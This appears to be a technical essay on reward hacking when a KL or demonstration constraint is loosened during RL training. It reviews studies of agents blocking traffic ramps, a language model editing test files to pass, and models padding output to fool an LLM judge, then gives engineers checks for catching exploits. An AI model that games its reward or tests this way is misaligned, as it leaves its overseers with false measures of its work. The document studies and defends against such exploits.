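To build a quantilizer, Carey trained a network by behavior cloning on the top fraction q of human attempts, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 1 this is plain imitation. Carey published results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs of each.

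In all three tasks, every quantilizer earned more true reward than the agent trained only on the proxy. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, and the other quantilizers did about as well as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but it outperformed the imitator only in Hopper.

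The shrinking amount of training data may explain some of this. With q = 0.01, the network learns from about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Hopper's proxy, forward lean, also picked out good attempts, because people who leaned further forward tended to travel further. Of the three tasks, the quantilizer's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, but the quantilizer did not perform best there. Carey notes that a network trained on samples only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

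Lowering q resembles lowering an imitation weight, but even at q = 0.01 the network learned only from things people had done, while the proxy optimizer learned from no human data. An annealed agent spends much of its training between these two conditions, a range Carey's experiments did not test. The exploits appeared with no constraint but not under a strong one, so the experiments don't establish how weak the constraint can become before the exploits appear.

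### The weight at which true reward collapses

Laidlaw and colleagues filled in much of this gap. They trained agents in five environments with up to 14 weights on the same penalty, ran each weight five times, and reported the true reward every time. The environments include the diabetes simulator and a traffic simulator in which computer-driven cars share a highway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. In the traffic simulator, the true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. An agent that maximizes the proxy permanently stops a car on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely but traps everyone behind the stopped car.

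The reference policy is a clone of a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, for two KL penalties, one that compares action probabilities and one that compares occupancy measures.

| Weight | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.11 | −2.14 |
| 0.005 | −2.15 | −2.08 |
| 0.0025 | −1.98 | −1.94 |
| 0.001 | −1.73 | −2.30 |
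| 0.0005 | −1.52 | −1.99 |
| 0.00025 | −1.33 | −1.51 |
| 0.0001 | −45.72 | −1.25 |
| 0.00005 | −49.99 | −53.39 |
| 0.00001 | −54.84 | −58.85 |

The reference policy scores −2.28, an agent with no penalty −57.38, and an agent trained directly on the true reward −0.93.

With the penalty on action probabilities, every cut in the weight from 0.005 to 0.00025 improved the true reward. The next cut, by a factor of 2.5, made it 34 times worse. Because the best weight was right next to those with the worst outcomes, an engineer who could see the actual commute times would have had good reason to keep lowering the weight until the collapse. A decay like DAPG's, which cuts the weight by 5% per iteration, would make that last cut in 18 iterations.

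The same penalty on action probabilities stopped working in the other environments. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political cost. In the tomato world, a robot waters plants but can also stand in a spot from which all the plants look watered. The language model trains on the scores of a small reward model, while a much larger one supplies the true reward.

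| Environment | Reference policy | Best with the penalty | Last weight before the fall | Next weight tested | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | 0.00025 (−1.33) | 0.0001 (−45.7) | −57.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | 0.006 (−12.26) | 0.003 (−23.5) | −29.6 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | 0.015 (−84.1) | 0.006 (−154.5) | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 0.025 (16.81) | 0.008 (12.73) | 9.16 |
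| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 0.008 (6.10) | 0.004 (4.59) | 2.35 |

True reward falls abruptly in traffic and gradually in the diabetes simulator, where it goes from −84 to −155, −270, −460 and −590 as the weight drops from 0.015 to 0.0006. A gradual decline would give an engineer time to react, but only if they measure the patient's health and not just the proxy.

The medians also don't show the first failures. In the pandemic simulator, the median at a weight of 0.012 was −12.30, practically the same as the reference policy's, but the standard deviation across the five runs rose from 0.14 to 9.27. At least one run must have done far worse than the rest. In the language model experiment, one of five runs exploited the reward even at the best KL weight. Another language model preferred that run's answers to the reference model's only 12% of the time, compared with a median of 51.5% for the five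 runs. Exploitation therefore begins over a range of weights in which some runs find the exploit and others don't. A team that trains a single agent at a weight in that range could see no sign of trouble, then repeat the training and get the exploit.

In the traffic environment, the collapse still occurred under an occupancy penalty, but at a lower weight and after more improvement. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty on action probabilities left the agent no better than the reference policy, while a KL penalty on the states the agent visited raised true reward from −12.26 to −10.24.

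### Choosing the weight without seeing the true reward

The weight at which collapse occurs differs a lot between tasks, even after adjusting for the scale of the rewards, so a weight that is safe in one task can be ten times too small in another. When each weight is divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, the collapse occurs between 1.25 and 0.5 in traffic and between 0.075 and 0.0375 in the pandemic simulator.

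For their preferred penalty, which uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight from theory:

λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, both measured on the reference policy's behavior. The chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare behavior much more heavily than KL does. With r = 0.8, the formula gives a weight of 0.6σ. In their experiments, the best weight was 0.2σ in three of the four environments where they tested this penalty on states and actions together. In the pandemic simulator it was 0.02σ, and halving it again caused a collapse.

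This formula has no term for the agent's skill. The weight it gives depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward under ordinary behavior, which doesn't change when the agent overtakes its demonstrators. Annealing the weight to zero amounts to assuming that r is 1.

In practice nobody knows r exactly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their best settings using the true reward, which a designer with a flawed proxy doesn't have. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments, agents in some environments still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reaches, because the network that estimates the occupancy difference hadn't trained long enough to detect them. Training it longer greatly reduced such visits. An occupancy penalty can therefore be weaker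 than its weight suggests.

### Where the comparison with annealing breaks down

Each of these runs used a fixed constraint weight. In the traffic, diabetes and pandemic experiments, the agent started as a copy of the reference policy and trained at a weight such as 0.0001 from the first iteration. An annealed agent would reach 0.0001 after long training at higher weights, with a different policy and critic.

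That history could help or hurt. A traffic agent that has already learned to merge smoothly might keep doing so, because any small change, such as braking briefly on the ramp, would earn less. It might instead have drifted toward behavior from which the exploit is easy to find. The time spent at each weight also matters, since a fast schedule could pass through the dangerous range before the agent finds the exploit and then leave the agent unprotected for the rest of training.

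Ackermann and colleagues' study of reference resets shows that training history can matter a lot. Resets are equivalent in theory to a smaller fixed weight, but none of the smaller fixed weights they tried did as well on their summarization task. With a one-billion-parameter model, the summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed weight. Resets helped three of the four models and made no real difference to the fourth. Two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced different results, so we can't simply infer a schedule's final result from a run that uses its final weight throughout.

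The sweeps are better evidence about which behaviors become possible at each weight than about when an annealed agent will adopt them. In the traffic simulator, they show that at a weight of 0.0001, blocking the ramp earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and that agents starting from ordinary driving can learn to do it.

### Atari agents with a learned reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, lowered a demonstration constraint during training, though not because of exploits. They trained DQfD, the agent with a permanent margin loss on recorded steps, on nine games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a network learned a reward that fit the annotator's choices. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the real score, so the researchers could compare the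 learned reward with the true one.

As long as new comparisons kept coming in, the agents' exploits did not last. The researchers then froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the learned reward kept climbing while the game score plummeted. The margin loss was probably still on, because agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and would have had no score to lose. If so, a constant demonstration constraint was not enough to stop the exploits without new feedback on the reward.

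Agents with demonstrations also exploited mistakes in rewards that were still receiving feedback. Human annotators of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Seaquest, the researchers had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty. The agent never learned to surface its submarine, because the extra time it could spend shooting enemies made up for the penalty. It scored about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the real score reached 12,400 and the demonstrators averaged 74,374.

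Ibarz and colleagues briefly describe their annealing experiment in a list of ideas that didn't work. The demonstrator played Enduro, a racing game, rather badly, so the team gradually removed the margin loss during training. The Enduro score rose, as they had hoped, but the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss decreased.

Among these studies, this experiment comes closest to the one an engineer would want, because it has a demonstration constraint that shrinks to zero, an imperfect learned reward and a separate true score. But Ibarz and colleagues published no numbers for it, and the fall in score has two possible explanations. The agents may have lost the guidance they needed to find reward in two games that are very hard to explore, or they may have started to exploit the learned reward once free of the demonstrations, as agents did in the same two games when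 the reward was frozen. A plot of learned reward against game score would have distinguished these explanations, since the learned reward would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

### Language models with and without a KL penalty

Studies of reward hacking in language models often include a KL penalty as a baseline. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school math problems with two rewards. One was a fixed rule that checks the final answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from another small language model, which has access to the correct answer but is easy to exploit. The table shows the share of test problems each model actually solved.

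| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty made the smaller model worse and the larger one no better, so dropping it made sense. When the judge gave the reward, the larger model trained without the penalty ended up far below where it started. The unpenalized models had learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. In the smaller model's run, the judge's scores rose sharply while the share of problems solved peaked early.

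The same penalty on the same problems did not help under one reward but added more than 50 percentage points under the other, which matters for anyone who tunes a constraint on one reward and reuses the setting with another. The larger of the two models gained more from the penalty. Its results include no measure of spread between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large for noise alone to explain. Ackermann and colleagues' method, which steers training toward flat regions of the reward, beat the penalty in all four rows.

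In most sweeps of the KL weight, smaller penalties go along with more reward hacking, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger weight keeps the model closer to its reference but leaves it less room to explore, since the penalty treats every departure alike. That paper's method suppresses only updates for which the reward model is unreliable, and it reached a higher true reward at a moderate distance from the reference than any of the KL weights did.

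A KL penalty did not stop a language model from cheating in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a small program, and was supposed to return its solution along with the unchanged test file. The proxy reward ran the solution against the returned test file, so the model could pass by editing the test. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, and 10% of them cheated in this way. After training on the demonstrations, the model went through reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, and it cheated more than 96% of the time at each weight.

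Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty comparing the models token by token, since a cheating answer reuses most of the tokens of an honest one. That is plausible, but the weights were also very small. Under the exponential tilting formula, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between two equally rewarded behaviors. Suppose the starting model solved 20% of the puzzles and cheated on 10%. At the optimum it would then cheat between a third and four-fifths of the time, depending on how evenly its successes were spread over the puzzles. Always cheating, instead of cheating a third of the time, adds 1.1 nats to the KL divergence, which at the largest weight tested is a penalty of 0.011 against a reward of 1. A penalty that small could not steer training away from a trick that works on every puzzle. The experiment shows that weak KL penalties fail here but provides little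 evidence about strong ones.

Their alternative is also a demonstration constraint. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations, much as in adversarial imitation. The model's reward is 1 for passing the test or 0 for failing, multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. With this reward and a KL weight of 0.001, the model cheated 1% of the time and its real success rate rose from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the two rewards mattered because a cheating answer could still earn the point for passing when Damani and colleagues added them instead.

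Cheating began to spread around step 30 and then died out. Damani and colleagues suspect that once many of the model's answers cheated, the discriminator learned to associate cheating with the model, and the reward for it dropped. This kind of constraint gets stronger when the agent drifts toward something the demonstrators rarely did, which is the reverse of what a Q-filter does. They caution that the method depends on mostly honest demonstrations and won't always prevent reward hacking. They also did not test removing the discriminator late in training, so the result doesn't show whether cheating would have returned without it.

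### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies took a game or robot task with a known exploit, lowered the constraint during a run, and recorded when the exploit appeared. Ibarz and colleagues did not check for exploits when they lowered the constraint, and Laidlaw and colleagues, who did check, did not lower it during a run.

The traffic simulator would suit such a test. An engineer could start the KL weight at 0.01 and lower it at DAPG's rate. The weight would pass 0.00025, the last safe value in the sweep, after 72 iterations and reach 0.0001 after 90. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic runs last 250 iterations, so the agent would have plenty of time to find the exploit. Logging the average speed, the commute time and the number of cars stuck on the ramp at every iteration would show when the two rewards diverge. The test would need several runs because only some agents exploit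 the flawed reward near the threshold.

If blocking began around iteration 90, a sweep of fixed weights would be a good guide to how far a schedule can safely lower the weight. If it began much later, or only in some runs, the time spent under the constraint would itself have given some protection. Raising the weight again after the first blocked ramp would then test whether restoring the constraint can undo an exploit the agent has already learned.

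## Deciding whether to remove the constraint and what to check

No published run shows when exploits appear as a demonstration constraint loosens, so engineers have to find out for their own agent and reward. The five steps are to identify what the constraint does, choose a measure of true performance, train at several fixed constraint strengths, inspect where the agent departs most from the reference policy, and decide how much of the constraint to release and when to restore it.

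### Identify what the constraint does

A constraint can help the agent find reward, keep training stable, preserve habits that the reward doesn't measure, or block exploits. To test whether the agent still needs help finding reward, an engineer can copy the agent, set the copy's imitation weight λ to zero, and train it a little longer. If the copy keeps succeeding, the agent no longer needs the constraint to find reward.

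Training may still need a constraint for stability after the agent outperforms its demonstrators. Some training programs reuse each batch of attempts for several updates, and the policy can drift away from the version that produced them. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test with reward only at the end of each attempt, in which removing the KL penalty made errors grow during training instead of shrink. That penalty compared the policy with its own recent version, so an engineer who only needs stability can use a similar penalty and drop the demonstrations.

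In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse. But a weight that small doesn't protect against reward exploits. If an exploit gets 0.01 more reward than honest behavior, the best policy under this penalty makes the exploit's odds e^100 times what they are under the reference policy.

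The constraint's role as a safeguard against reward exploits is the hardest to identify, because the exploits it prevents don't appear in the agent's behavior. Engineers can list what the reward leaves out and measure how often the reference policy exploits the reward. As Moya and colleagues point out, a limit on KL divergence keeps exploits rare only if they are already rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need to sample about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

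### Choose a measure that training never uses

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that was rewarded separately for correct answers and good behavior. At step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell, and only a test on held-out questions revealed this.

The measure should also be of a different kind from the reward, because scoring new test cases with the same checker would repeat its errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways of improving an image generator's pictures: training the model by reinforcement learning, or drawing 16 pictures from the untrained model and keeping the best. Among pictures that people rated correct, the automatic checker used as the reward passed 85.6% of those from the trained model but only 61.8% of those from the untrained model. A comparison using that checker would therefore have been biased toward the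 trained model.

An average can hide losses on some kinds of cases. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on math problems without regularization, its accuracy on the easiest fifth of categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9% after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Engineers should check each kind of case separately.

Once a team uses a measure to choose λ, that measure is no longer an independent check on the result. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a small reasoning model whose developers used validation scores to decide when to intervene in training. Those scores came partly from the benchmarks they later reported, which probably inflates the final results a little. Holding back a second measure until the end avoids this.

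### Train at several fixed strengths

The next step is to train agents at several values of λ, including zero, and plot proxy reward, true performance and KL divergence for each. Performance in the traffic simulator went from its best to collapse when λ fell by a factor of 2.5, so the values should be close together near the point where true performance peaks. Each value needs several runs. If the agent finds the exploit in one run in five at a given λ, a set of three runs will not show it about half the time, and a set of ten will not show it about 11% of the time.

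| Proxy reward as λ falls | True performance as λ falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The constraint is only holding the agent back |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | The agent reaches an exploit at low weights |
| Rises | Equally poor at every weight | The constraint does not block the exploit |
| Falls | Falls | The agent still needs the demonstrations to find reward |

The third pattern does occur. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes language models trained on a flawed judge's scores with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a better judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

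When the reward is only pass or fail, theory predicts that a sweep over constraint weights will not find a good one. The exponential tilting formula preserves the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded behaviors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that cheating therefore makes up the same share of the accepted answers to each question as it does under the reference policy, whatever the weight. In practice, training can push cheating well above that share, as in Damani and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

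### Methods for choosing the coefficient

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, give the weight a concrete meaning. They imagine a monitor who reads a model's outputs one by one and shuts the model down once a statistical test shows that it isn't the reference model. The model earns reward until then. The monitor needs about log(1/α)/KL outputs, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms, so the model earns the most by maximizing

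average reward / KL divergence from the reference model

Harris and colleagues prove that the best policy for this goal is also the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty whose weight equals the highest reward per unit of divergence that any policy can achieve.

To find this weight, they train a model with the weight set to the midpoint of a range. If the model's average reward exceeds the weight times its divergence, the weight is too small and they keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise they keep the lower half. Five training runs narrow the range by a factor of 32.

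The method assumes that the reference model's average reward is below zero. Otherwise the trained model could copy the reference model and collect reward forever without detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's average reward plus a small margin from the reward. The margin is the smallest improvement worth retraining for.

They tested the method on two language models that earned reward for writing longer continuations of "Once upon a time". It chose weights that lengthened the stories without a sharp loss of coherence. An ordinary grid of weights, with the same number of training runs, often gave results nearer one extreme of the trade-off between length and coherence. They call this evidence preliminary, and it covers one prompt and one simple reward.

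As a safeguard, the method has a gap, because the true reward appears nowhere in it. In the three-action robot example from earlier, the method's choice of λ depends heavily on the margin:

| Margin | Chosen λ | Exploit probability | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.3% | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 15% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.21 |

The reference policy's true reward is 1.10, so the two larger margins make the robot worse than the people it learned from. A larger margin requires the policy to gain more proxy reward, and the exploit is the easiest way to gain it.

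Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes an older method that sets a target divergence instead of a weight. After each update, a controller raises the weight if the divergence is above the target and lowers it if below, by at most 2% at a time. Runs are then easier to compare because they end up at about the same divergence, but someone still has to choose the target.

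Other methods vary the constraint's strength within a run. For models that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) set the strength separately for each pair in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Chai adjusts it according to each batch's uncertainty and the measured drift in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*.

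Many engineers probably start from a default. *RL Hyperparameters*, a tutorial for Thinking Machines' training service, gives a default KL weight of 0 and suggests starting at 0.05, then adjusting based on reward curves. An engineer who looks only at those curves would lower the weight whenever the proxy reward stalled, which can let the agent exploit flaws in the proxy.

### Inspect the largest departures

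At each step, the training program can compute log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)], which measures how much more likely the agent was than the reference policy to choose that action. An engineer can rank attempts by the sum of these values, then watch the highest-ranked ones and a random sample.

Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch the total KL divergence over an attempt applies here, but the largest values at single tokens matter too. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) explains why, using language models rewarded when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own answers. Such a model can keep its reasoning almost unchanged and shift only the few answer tokens, which earns a lot of reward for a small KL penalty.

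The ranking misses exploits that the reference policy already makes fairly likely, and it is unreliable in states the demonstrators never visited. Reading a random sample of outputs helps with the first problem, because a reader can spot some exploits without a divergence calculation. The visual-reasoning model, for example, sometimes gave an answer with no reasoning. When its developers added a reward for length, it inserted extra empty reasoning tags to collect that reward.

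Ackermann and colleagues found another warning sign, a rise in the size of the training gradient when their model began to exploit its judge. They caution that an exploit in a flat region of the reward would not cause this rise.

### Six ways to loosen the constraint

| Option | Evidence in its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | High final scores in games and in many language models | Nothing limits an exploit once the agent finds it |
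| Minimum weight | Prevents collapse, even at 0.0001 | Usually too small to outweigh an exploit |
| Fixed divergence budget | Puts a ceiling on the probability of rare exploits | The ceiling is often high, and real improvements use up the same budget |
| Release only in reviewed states or skills | Follows from theory, with little direct testing | Takes review time, and the agent may reach unreviewed states |
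| Newer, reviewed reference policy | Better results than a fixed reference in several language models | Each replacement permits more drift from the demonstrators |
| Repair the reward or simulator, then release | Better performance after repair | Works only for flaws that people find |

With a divergence budget, the highest probability the exploit can reach depends on how rare it is under the reference policy. The table gives this maximum, assuming the agent uses the whole budget on the exploit.

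| Budget per attempt | Exploit at 1 in 1,000 | Exploit at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% |

How the agent diverges from the reference policy also matters. Drawing 16 attempts from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward produces a divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, by the formula in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* This makes no attempt more than 16 times as likely, so an exploit that the reference policy uses in 1 of 1,000 attempts would appear at most 1.6% of the time. An agent allowed to diverge by the same 1.8 nats in any way could use the exploit 36% of the time. Picking the best of several attempts is therefore much safer for the same divergence, but a robot can do this only if it can rehearse in a simulator.

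The constraint can be removed in reviewed states alone by setting λ to zero there and keeping it elsewhere. People have to choose these states, since a Q-filter would choose them using the same reward that may be flawed. *GARDO* supports the general idea by arguing that a penalty is unnecessary where the proxy reward ranks outputs correctly. For example, an engineer might remove the constraint on a robot's grasping after reviewing that skill, but keep the constraint on how the arm moves near people. A new grasp can change how the next skill starts, so the review also has to cover the transition between them.

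Replacing the reference policy is the most common compromise in language-model training. *FABSVer* (2026) describes periodically making the current model the new reference because, late in training, the reward rose slowly and the divergence barely increased. Nvidia's team did the same when validation scores fell or stalled, and after one reset a coding score recovered from a sharp decline.

Resetting the reference while the score is falling is a safety risk, because if the fall came from an exploit the model had found, the reset would make that exploit part of the new reference. The new reference should be a version that people have reviewed. Even then, each replacement multiplies the drift that the penalty permits, as the re-anchoring calculation showed.

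Repairing the reward has the best evidence, though mostly from work on language models. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on command-line tasks, using an automatic check to decide whether each task was done. They had another language model audit 14,601 tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to require the correct solution and 10.9% left the answer where the agent could find it.

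They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and trained with no KL penalty. On an easier benchmark, the model trained on the repaired tasks scored 65.6%, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on the original tasks. On a harder benchmark, the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't audit the repaired tasks again, so the number of remaining flaws is unknown.

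Changing the form of the reward can remove a class of exploits. *What Broke & Why* changed its reward to award the behavior points only when the answer was correct, so the model could no longer earn them without a correct answer.

Repairs also depend on where people look for flaws. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains that correcting a judge with samples from the original model is not enough, because the judge is already right on those samples. The samples need to include outputs that a model would produce if it trained hard on the judge. A team could therefore remove the constraint from a test copy of the agent in a simulator, see which flaws it exploits, repair them and then train the real agent.

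### Set the condition for restoring it

Before releasing the constraint, engineers should write down the condition for restoring it, because a new high score could make them reluctant to do so later. The condition could be a fall in the independent measure, a growing gap between that measure and the proxy, or any exploit found in a weekly sample of attempts. They should also save a copy of the last reviewed policy.

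Harris and colleagues' monitor could be used to detect drift in the policy. When they replaced a small model with a version trained to write longer text, their test detected the change after 5.3 outputs on average, with false alarms in 1% of trials. A comparison test needed 9.5 outputs and gave false alarms in 15%. The monitor only shows that the policy has changed, so someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

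When the condition is met, going back to the saved policy is safer than raising λ on the current one, because nobody has shown that a restored penalty removes an exploit the agent has already learned. However, *GLM-5* (2026) shows that after several stages of reinforcement learning, training a large language model to match its own earlier versions can recover skills that later stages eroded.

### What language-model developers do

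Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, originally included a KL penalty toward the starting model. Many later models were trained without it, including GLM-5, *MiMo* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and the science and math model *Aryabhata 2* (2026). Others kept it, including *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst materials, and *E-MRL* (2026), which analyzes tumors in 3D scans.

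| Model | KL term toward the reference | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo* | Dropped | Frees the model to improve, with no loss of stability |
| *Olmo 3* | Dropped | Allows larger updates and caused no over-optimization |
| *GLM-5* | Dropped | Faster improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Dropped | The reference model did not fit in GPU memory |
| *Tmax* | Dropped | A small penalty lowered reward |
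| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001, with resets | Stability, varied outputs, less overfitting to spurious rewards |
| *CatalyticMLLM* | Kept | Prevents worse language, format drift and "exploitative outputs" |
| *E-MRL* | Kept | Prevents reward hacking |

Some developers have dropped the penalty. The makers of the Kimi models kept it for stability in a 2025 report cited by Ackermann and colleagues, but Lambert notes that the later Kimi recipes, K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

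The reasons for dropping the penalty are mostly speed, scores and, in one case, memory. Lambert defends the practice by arguing that rewards a program can check are much harder to exploit than rewards from a learned model. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' results, in which dropping the penalty did no harm when the reward came from a fixed rule and great harm when it came from an exploitable judge. But the Tmax audit suggests that many automatic checks are weaker than they look, so having a program check the reward is not enough on its own to justify dropping the penalty.

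Developers who drop the penalty usually design the reward to be harder to exploit. GLM-5's developers combine fixed rules, a learned reward model and a language model that writes evaluations. They consider the learned reward model the easiest to exploit, and the written evaluations more robust but noisier. They also train on answers written by experts to avoid a formulaic style. Aryabhata 2's reward multiplies accuracy by format, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. Several teams also limit how far each update moves from the version that generated the data, but this does not limit total drift over many updates.

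### Whether a temporary constraint is a safeguard

One view is that a constraint engineers must drop to reach top performance is a poor safeguard, because the pressure to remove it is strongest when the agent is most able to find exploits. The developers' reasons above support this. If they drop a safeguard because the reference model doesn't fit in memory, they weren't relying on it much.

Another view is that a constraint can be a useful temporary safeguard. Early in training, it keeps a physical robot from flailing at its surroundings and gives people time to find flaws in the reward before the agent does. In high-stakes states, such as when a robot arm moves close to a person, a strange movement could injure someone, so the performance lost by keeping the constraint is tiny compared with the harm it might prevent.

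The second view seems right about where a constraint is useful, and the first about how much to rely on it. Time under the constraint helps only if someone uses it to look for flaws. Otherwise, the constraint only postpones the exploit until an engineer anneals λ to zero.

### A worked case: 95% success, rising after release

Suppose a robot arm stacks bricks and a camera above the table reports 95% success. An engineer sets λ to zero and trains for another day, and the camera reports 98%. (The numbers in this case are invented.)

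The rise could be due to chance. With 100 attempts before and 100 after, a gap of 3 points is barely larger than its standard error of 2.6 points. With 1,000 attempts each, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the rise measured by the camera is almost certainly not due to chance.

Next, a person tests each stack by hand to see whether the bricks are locked together, without knowing which policy built it or what the camera reported. If the robot has improved, the pass rate might rise from 94% to 97%. If it has found an exploit, such as holding a brick close to the lens, the pass rate might fall from 94% to 80%. The fall can be much larger than the 3-point rise because the agent may use the exploit in attempts where it would otherwise have locked the bricks together. Testing 200 stacks from each policy would reveal a fall that large, but confirming a 3-point gain takes about 1,000 from each.

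Other checks show what changed:

| Check | If the robot has improved | If it exploits the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hand test of the stacks | Rises along with the camera's score | Stays level or falls |
| Videos of the largest departures from the reference policy | Better alignment, or a new but sensible technique | Bricks held near the lens |
| The same starting positions for both policies | Old failures become properly locked stacks | Old failures count as successes with no stack, and some good stacks disappear |
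| A second camera at the side | Agrees with the first | Disagrees in the suspicious attempts |
| Force, speed and wear on the bricks | Within the usual limits | May be normal, so this check alone proves little |

The last row also covers a third possibility, in which the robot really does stack more bricks but slams them together. It would pass both the camera and the hand test, but the bricks would wear out sooner. A measure of true performance has to include whatever else the owner cares about.

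Watching a few random videos is a weak check when the trick is rare. If the robot uses it in 1% of attempts, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 random videos will show it. Ranking the attempts by how far they depart from the reference policy should put the ones with the trick near the top, since no demonstrator held a brick up to the lens.

If every check points to an improvement, the engineer can keep the new policy and save it as the reviewed reference. If the robot is exploiting the camera, the engineer should return to the 95% policy, add the side camera to the reward and release the policy from the constraint again. Often the robot will both align the bricks better and sometimes use the trick. Raising λ would suppress both the better alignment and the trick, whereas adding the side camera removes only the trick. If the retrained robot reaches 98% again and the hand test confirms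 the result, the better alignment was real.
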